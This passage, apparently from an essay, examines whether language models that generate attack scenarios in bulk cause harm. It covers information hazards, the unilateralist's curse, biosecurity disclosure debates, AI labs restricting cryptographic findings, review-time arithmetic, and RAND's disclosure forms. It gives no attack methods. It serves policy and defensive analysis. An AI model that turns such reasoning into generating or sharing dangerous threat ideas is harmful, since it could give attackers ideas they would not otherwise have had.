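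The person who merges the lists can still show automation bias. Hiding the source of each entry would help reduce it, as it would in scoring, and so would attaching evidence. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can make people rely too much on AI, but reduce this overreliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. A link to the page where a librarian creates accounts would therefore probably be more useful than a paragraph arguing that the threat is serious.

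A direct test would randomly assign teams to the three workflows and give them equal time, including time for merging. The system would need some planted flaws that the model usually finds and others that it usually misses. Researchers could then count the flaws each team found and the number of different flaws the teams found between them.

### Generated scenarios in a nuclear crisis

Writing first or keeping lists separate takes time that leaders in a nuclear crisis may not have. Some scholars worry that generated scenarios could then narrow strategic imagination. If planners read many vivid accounts of escalation, they might come to treat an unlikely path to nuclear war as a normal part of their plans. A fluent explanation of an opponent's motives could make an ambiguous troop movement look plainly hostile. Each side might also prepare for its own scenarios, and those preparations could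 seem to confirm the other side's fears.

This argument is not backed by an experiment, and the crises that illustrate it are fictional. The worry about escalation stories is still plausible, because a machine-generated path to war gives a cause for every step, and a single stated cause was enough to mislead Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters.

Machine suggestions could also broaden analysts' thinking. A model could suggest how a move looks from the other side, or propose a way to back down that exhausted advisers had missed. Leaders also may not accept the output so readily. In a 2024 exercise about a crisis over Taiwan, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, participants delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. This suggests they were cautious about the recommendations, although delay can be dangerous too. Future exercises could test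 whether machine suggestions narrow thinking by giving some teams generated scenarios and others scenarios written by staff, then counting how many ways to avoid escalation each team considered before it acted.

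## Can generating attack ideas in bulk cause harm?

Generating attack ideas in bulk could give attackers ideas they would not otherwise have had, and it could take up time that defenders need for real flaws. Simple arithmetic is enough to show the second harm. Evidence for the first comes from cases in which people made a dangerous discovery or drew attention to a threat. None of these cases is an attack that began with a machine-generated scenario, so the extra danger from language models is still unproven.

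### When true information is dangerous

In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues applied the idea to biology in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018). They argued that biosecurity rules still focus on dangerous materials, although information is increasingly the main concern.

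Biological information doesn't divide neatly into safe and dangerous, because the same finding may help one person treat a disease and another spread it. The danger also depends on who could use the information. Only something like a large state could build a nuclear weapon, even with perfect knowledge, but one person could exploit a flaw in a bank's software.

The risk of publishing attack ideas also depends on the number and skill of the likely attackers. A few highly skilled attackers probably know the easy ideas already, so defenders lose little by sharing them. Publishing even an easy idea can be risky if there are many unskilled attackers, because most of them might never have thought of it.

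Language models complicate this reasoning because an unskilled attacker can ask one for ideas. If any public chatbot will write a scenario, a security team adds only slightly to the danger by publishing it. But if the team also says that its experts checked the scenario and found it would work, the attacker learns something the chatbot could not reliably provide.

Lewis and colleagues suggest asking how much the information adds to what is already widely available. If an attack requires several pieces of knowledge, the hardest piece to find is the most dangerous to reveal. Information can also become more dangerous as techniques get cheaper. When it is unclear how dangerous information is, they recommend caution, because underestimating the danger usually does more harm than overestimating it.

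A warning can cause harm even if it describes no method. According to Lewis and colleagues, Japan took Western powers' public rejection of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols as a sign that such weapons were useful, and went on to develop and use them. Bakerlee and Alexanian, in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, cite a 1999 email in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, an al-Qaeda leader, wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to make. The claim that they were simple to make was at least exaggerated, since al-Qaeda's plan for a large-scale release came to nothing. A false claim isn't an information hazard under Bostrom's definition, but it can still inspire someone to try, which matters for machine-generated scenarios because many of them are wrong.

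### The least cautious person decides

Bakerlee and Alexanian describe 25 people who independently discover the same dangerous idea. Twenty-four keep it to themselves, but the twenty-fifth publishes it, and nobody can take it back. In this situation, called the unilateralist's curse, many people decide separately whether to publish, and the least cautious person's choice determines the outcome for everyone.

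Nobody in the group has to be malicious or even unusually reckless. Each person weighs the benefits of publishing against the harm, and each may misjudge them. The person who most overestimates the benefits is the one who publishes. A larger group is more likely to include someone who makes a large mistake. If each of n people has a probability q of publishing, and they decide independently, then

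P(someone publishes) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 0.05, so that each person is 95% likely to stay silent, the results are:

| People who have the idea | Chance that someone publishes it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 25 | 72% |
| 100 | 99% |

The formula overstates the danger if people share the same training or consult one another, because their decisions are then less independent. Bakerlee and Alexanian recommend consulting others. If the 25 people in this example required a majority in favour, they would almost never publish. However, they would have to tell one another the idea before voting, so a small trusted group would be more practical for making the decision. Letting any one member block publication would be too strict, because the most cautious person would decide for everyone and useful warnings might never appear.

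The curse applies to actions as well as publications. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, give the example of a rabbit disease that began to spread in New Zealand in 1997. The government had refused permission to use it for pest control, and the authorities believe farmers smuggled it in and released it anyway.

### More ideas, more people and less review

Making attack ideas easier to generate first increases their number. Crawford and colleagues think biosecurity researchers probably already outnumber people interested in bioterrorism, and are often better educated or more creative, so most new attack ideas could come from people trying to prevent attacks. Language models could widen the gap between the two groups' output. If one scenario in 200 contained something both new and dangerous, a list of 20 would have about a 10% chance of including at least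 one such scenario, and a list of 1,000 would have a 99% chance.

The real increase would be smaller, because models keep returning to the same few types of scenario. But defenders have good reasons to reduce that repetition, for example by giving each session a different persona. This helps them find neglected flaws in something like a login page, but it could also help someone find neglected ways to hurt people if used on another subject.

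More people will also have each idea. If ten teams give similar requests to the same model, several may get the same dangerous scenario, and each will decide separately whether to publish it. This repetition makes the unilateralist's curse more likely to apply. It also makes the idea less secret, since an attacker could probably get it the same way. The curse should be most serious when defenders can use models or private information that attackers lack, because several teams might then have an idea that few attackers could generate.

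Finally, generating scenarios in bulk leaves less time to review each one. An expert with 20 hours can spend an hour on each of 20 scenarios, but only 72 seconds on each of 1,000. A person may also notice that an idea is dangerous before writing it down, while a program can save 1,000 scenarios to a shared folder before anyone has read them.

### Should people brainstorm new threats at all?

Bakerlee and Alexanian's guidance, written for a biosecurity course and last updated in May 2024, advises participants to avoid brainstorming new ways to cause harm with biology. It recommends that they instead use well-known historical examples and consider defences that work against many threats, such as cleaner indoor air. Someone working on such defences may not need to know about a particular new weapon, because knowing would not change their work.

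In the guidance, Bakerlee and Alexanian also use a hypothetical example to illustrate how much harm early disclosure could do. They imagine a weapon design that accounts for 5% of catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years, and that people will widely discuss in ten years anyway. Revealing it now extends the period of exposure from 20 years to 30, an increase of 50%. They conclude that this could add 2.5 percentage points to the 30-year risk of a global biological catastrophe.

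That is correct only if the design by itself has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If 5% is the design's share of the total risk, as they first describe it, revealing the design raises the total by 2.5% of its previous value. For example, a 30-year risk of 2% would rise by 0.05 percentage points, to 2.05%. That increase is a fiftieth of the one they give, though it could still be a terrible result of one careless discussion.

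The guidance treats language models as a special case. It considers it generally safe to discuss how much information current models contain about well-known biological weapons, but warns that information about the models' ability to generate ideas for new weapons could be hazardous. Researchers who compared machine-generated and expert scenarios for biological weapons might therefore have to withhold their most interesting results, so public evidence could remain limited even if good tests existed.

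Many biosecurity experts think the caution has gone too far. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* presents the views of 11 of them. The careers organisation chose them for their experience, and they are not a representative sample. One struggled to define the problem when starting out in the field, because people would not say what it was. Another suspected that colleagues' threat models contained severe mistakes that nobody could correct without seeing the models. A third said that companies checking orders for synthetic DNA do not receive all the sequences that the government considers dangerous, so they may not recognise a dangerous order.

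Lewis and colleagues describe a case in which secrecy seems to have delayed correcting an error. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence as a precaution, which limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories later received samples, their results contradicted the finding about antitoxins.

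Openness can also help people notice a danger in time. Crawford and colleagues recount how, in 1972, a graduate student told other students about a virus experiment her laboratory was considering. The students pointed out that it might be dangerous, which the laboratory had not fully thought through.

Some supporters of openness also doubt that a lack of ideas is what holds attackers back. One of the 11 experts argued that an adversary skilled enough to use advanced biotechnology can already read the scientific literature, and that someone without those skills would struggle to use a new idea. Another thought that exciting stories about simple, devastating weapons inspire attackers more than realistic accounts of the cost, delays and risk of arrest. If so, a fluent machine-generated scenario that leaves out every obstacle may do more harm than a dull one that includes them.

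One expert who favored caution compared biological threats with the atomic bomb in the early 1940s, when even the possibility of such a weapon was secret. An attacker may learn a lot from discovering that something is possible.

The two sides disagree more about sharing ideas than about sharing instructions. Even an expert who thought people should talk about threats wanted to leave out recipes and step-by-step descriptions. Lewis and colleagues sensibly suggest considering the worst case when deciding whether to share an idea. They favour at least limited disclosure for the botulinum toxin because its worst case was a weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe. They set a higher bar for a 2001 experiment in which Australian researchers altered a mouse virus and found that it killed vaccinated mice. A similar change to smallpox, a related virus, could threaten civilisation. Still,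 some experts thought publishing the experiment had helped, because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough and prompted work on drugs.

### Why software is different

Openness about a weakness is easier to defend when someone can fix it quickly. Bakerlee and Alexanian note that people can usually patch a software vulnerability with some effort, whereas fixing a weakness in a biological system will often be vastly harder. If the college library learns that its login page reveals which names have accounts, a programmer can change the message, and a description of the old flaw is then of little use against that site. A vaccine or drug may take years to develop, and a published idea for a biological attack stays dangerous in the meantime.

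This difference also weakens the case against learning about specific threats in software. Cleaner air may protect people against many viruses, but a programmer cannot repair a missing permission check without knowing where it is. Bulk generation therefore has a clearer benefit in software, but also a clearer danger, because an attacker may need only a computer and some skill, not a laboratory.

Some software problems are closer to the biological case, because a company may no longer support an old product or its customers may not install the update. Weaknesses in cryptography are especially hard to fix. A flaw in the mathematics affects every system that relies on it, so thousands of organisations may have to replace their encryption. Even that will not protect messages that an adversary has already copied.

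### Keeping cryptographic weaknesses secret

Anthropic and OpenAI faced this problem in 2026. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, they disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum encryption standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

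The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the findings. They did not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were strengthening the safeguards on their models to stop the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both companies planned to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027.

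Three days earlier, US security agencies had publicly warned about discoveries by AI companies, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It listed several methods to remove but did not say that any of them was broken. A June order had given government agencies until 2035 to finish the change, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems.

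The warning reveals that weaknesses exist, which may encourage a capable adversary to look for them. But if the agencies had said nothing, operators would have had less reason to hurry. Announcing the danger while withholding the method is a reasonable compromise, although it prevents outsiders from checking how serious the weaknesses are. The secrecy may not last long, since two companies found weaknesses separately and a third organisation might do the same.

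Anthropic was more open about a different discovery, a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which some of the new standards depend on. It shared the results with the government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing them on 30 November. The attack would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists, so publication gave attackers little immediate help.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser defended this kind of research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), published the day before the joint statement, which cites it. She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing discovery. She argues that people come to trust cryptography when it survives attempts to break it, and that no one can assume mathematical discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products,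 but her argument does not depend on that interest.

The government seems to have been less sure. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported on 6 December that the administration had asked the companies to pause this work, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. The joint statement had not announced a pause. A day later, Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, relayed a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused the work, and that the NSA was considering whether to require security clearances and a first look at findings.

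According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the research. This is a problem for Goldwasser's position. A pause in America would not stop a Chinese laboratory from making the same discovery, but it would leave less for that laboratory to steal. The strength of the case for a pause therefore depends on how well the companies can protect their results and how soon others would find the weaknesses anyway, neither of which is publicly known.

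The case also differs from bulk scenario generation because the companies had found actual weaknesses, while most entries on a long machine-generated list may be useless to both attackers and defenders. The case does not show that restricting the findings prevented any harm, since nobody can yet observe what would have happened without the restrictions.

### The cost of reading 1,000 scenarios

Useless entries cause the other harm, which is the loss of defenders' time. Suppose that a model generates 1,000 scenarios and 3% of them are worth acting on. An analyst needs 15 minutes to check each one. The team can read everything, or it can first apply a filter that passes 80% of the useful scenarios and 10% of the rest. These numbers are invented:

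| | Read everything | Filter first |
|---|---|---|
| Useful scenarios to read | 30 | 0.80 × 30 = 24 |
| Other scenarios to read | 970 | 0.10 × 970 = 97 |
| Total reading time | 1,000 × 15 minutes = 250 hours | 121 × 15 minutes ≈ 30 hours |
| Useful scenarios lost | 0 | 6 |
| Reading time per useful scenario | 8.3 hours | 1.3 hours |

The filter saves about 220 hours and raises precision from 3% to 20%. If the team had only 30 hours and read the unfiltered list from the top, it would review about 120 scenarios and find three or four useful ones.

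The filter is worth using only if the team can accept losing the six scenarios it discards. Recovering them would take the remaining 220 hours, or about 37 hours each. A college library would probably accept the loss, but the operator of a nuclear plant might not. The six may also be the ones the team most needed, because a language model that scores familiar scenarios higher, if used as the filter, will tend to discard unusual ones that nobody on the team would have thought of.

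Checking a sample of the rejected scenarios is a weak test of the filter. The filter rejects 879, and reading a tenth of them takes another 22 hours. The sample has a roughly even chance of containing none of the six, so finding nothing would not show that the filter is safe. Testing the filter beforehand on scenarios that experts have already judged would be better.

Generating more scenarios soon stops being worthwhile. Suppose the team asks for 10,000 instead of 1,000, but the number of useful scenarios rises only from 30 to 40 because the model repeats itself. The same filter now passes 32 useful scenarios and 996 others. Reading them all takes 257 hours, which is 227 more than before, and yields only eight more useful scenarios. Merging duplicates beforehand would shorten the review.

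Real reviews also contain many bad entries, but a much smaller share than the 97% in the example. The bank's experts rejected 35% of Auspex's threats, and experts rejected 26% of the findings by penetration testers who used a model. These figures do not show whether reading the rejected entries kept anyone from fixing a real flaw. Long lists could plausibly delay repairs, or tire reviewers and make them prone to automation bias, but the arithmetic alone cannot establish how often this happens.

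Attackers, like defenders, would have to search a long list of mostly useless ideas for the few useful ones. Once defenders have filtered the list, confirmed the useful entries and ranked them by severity, an attacker who obtains the result can skip much of that work. The short, checked list therefore needs more protection than the raw output.

### Rules for storing and sharing scenarios

RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats and emerging technologies, has developed a procedure for deciding what to publish. The procedure, described in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), consists of two forms with 26 questions in total. The first form accompanies the research proposal. On it, researchers state whether the project might reveal new kinds of hazardous information, produce new examples of a known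 kind or make an existing hazard worse. If so, they describe the information, who could misuse it and how severe the harm could be, and explain how they plan to reduce the risk and share their results. They must also describe the benefits that would be lost by withholding the information.

The researchers complete the second form within eight weeks of starting, and no later than halfway through. It asks them to estimate probabilities and to consider whether anyone could prevent misuse, detect it early or trace it to the person responsible. They repeat both forms before publication, in case the project has produced something unexpected. The scores place the project in one of four risk groups. The last column below is a suggestion for adapting RAND's actions to generated scenarios:

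| Risk group | RAND's recommended action | Possible rule for a generated scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions | Store it with the ordinary threat model |
| Intermediate | Publish without hazardous details, such as methods | Share the weakness and the defence, but not the steps |
| High | Share only with people who need to know | Give it only to those who can fix the problem |
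| Critical | Do not conduct the research | Stop generating scenarios on that subject |

The probability scale works poorly for catastrophic risks. The lowest of its five levels seems to cover everything up to 20%, because it combines the two lowest ranges in the US intelligence standards. Atanda and colleagues warn that a risk matrix can put probabilities of 0.01% and 1% in the same category, and they recommend separate calculations for unlikely but severe events. They refined the questions through a tabletop exercise and trials on RAND projects, but this doesn't show that the procedure prevents misuse.

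RAND's process is meant for whole projects. The first form typically takes under 30 minutes and the second about an hour, so completing both for each of 1,000 scenarios could take up to 1,500 hours. A team should therefore assess the request before generating anything. A request for ways to misuse the library's login page would pass easily, but an open-ended request for new biological threats should not.

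Whoever writes the prompt can also limit detail by asking for the weakness, the likely harm and a possible defence, but no working instructions. This makes the output less useful to defenders, who often need to know the steps in order to interrupt them. An engineer who has to repair the flaw could work out those steps separately and keep them in a restricted record.

Someone should also review the output before the team stores it permanently. Some threat-modelling tools, such as ThreMoLIA, can retrieve earlier threat models and add them to new prompts, so a dangerous scenario in a shared store could reappear in the work of a team that was never meant to see it. Keeping new output in a temporary folder that only the reviewers can open, and deleting the entries they reject, would reduce that risk. Access limits work best early on. One expert RAND consulted warned that information is very difficult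 to control once the government has it, even when it is meant only for those who need to know.

Disclosure can then proceed in stages. For a flaw in the library's website, the team would tell the programmer first, then other colleges that use the same software. It would publish a general account only after those colleges had installed the repair. To avoid the unilateralist's curse, everyone with access should agree in advance who decides when to move to the next stage. They should also set a date for reviewing that decision, so that a temporary restriction does not become permanent by neglect. If a biological threat has no available defence, the team may never publish a general account of it.
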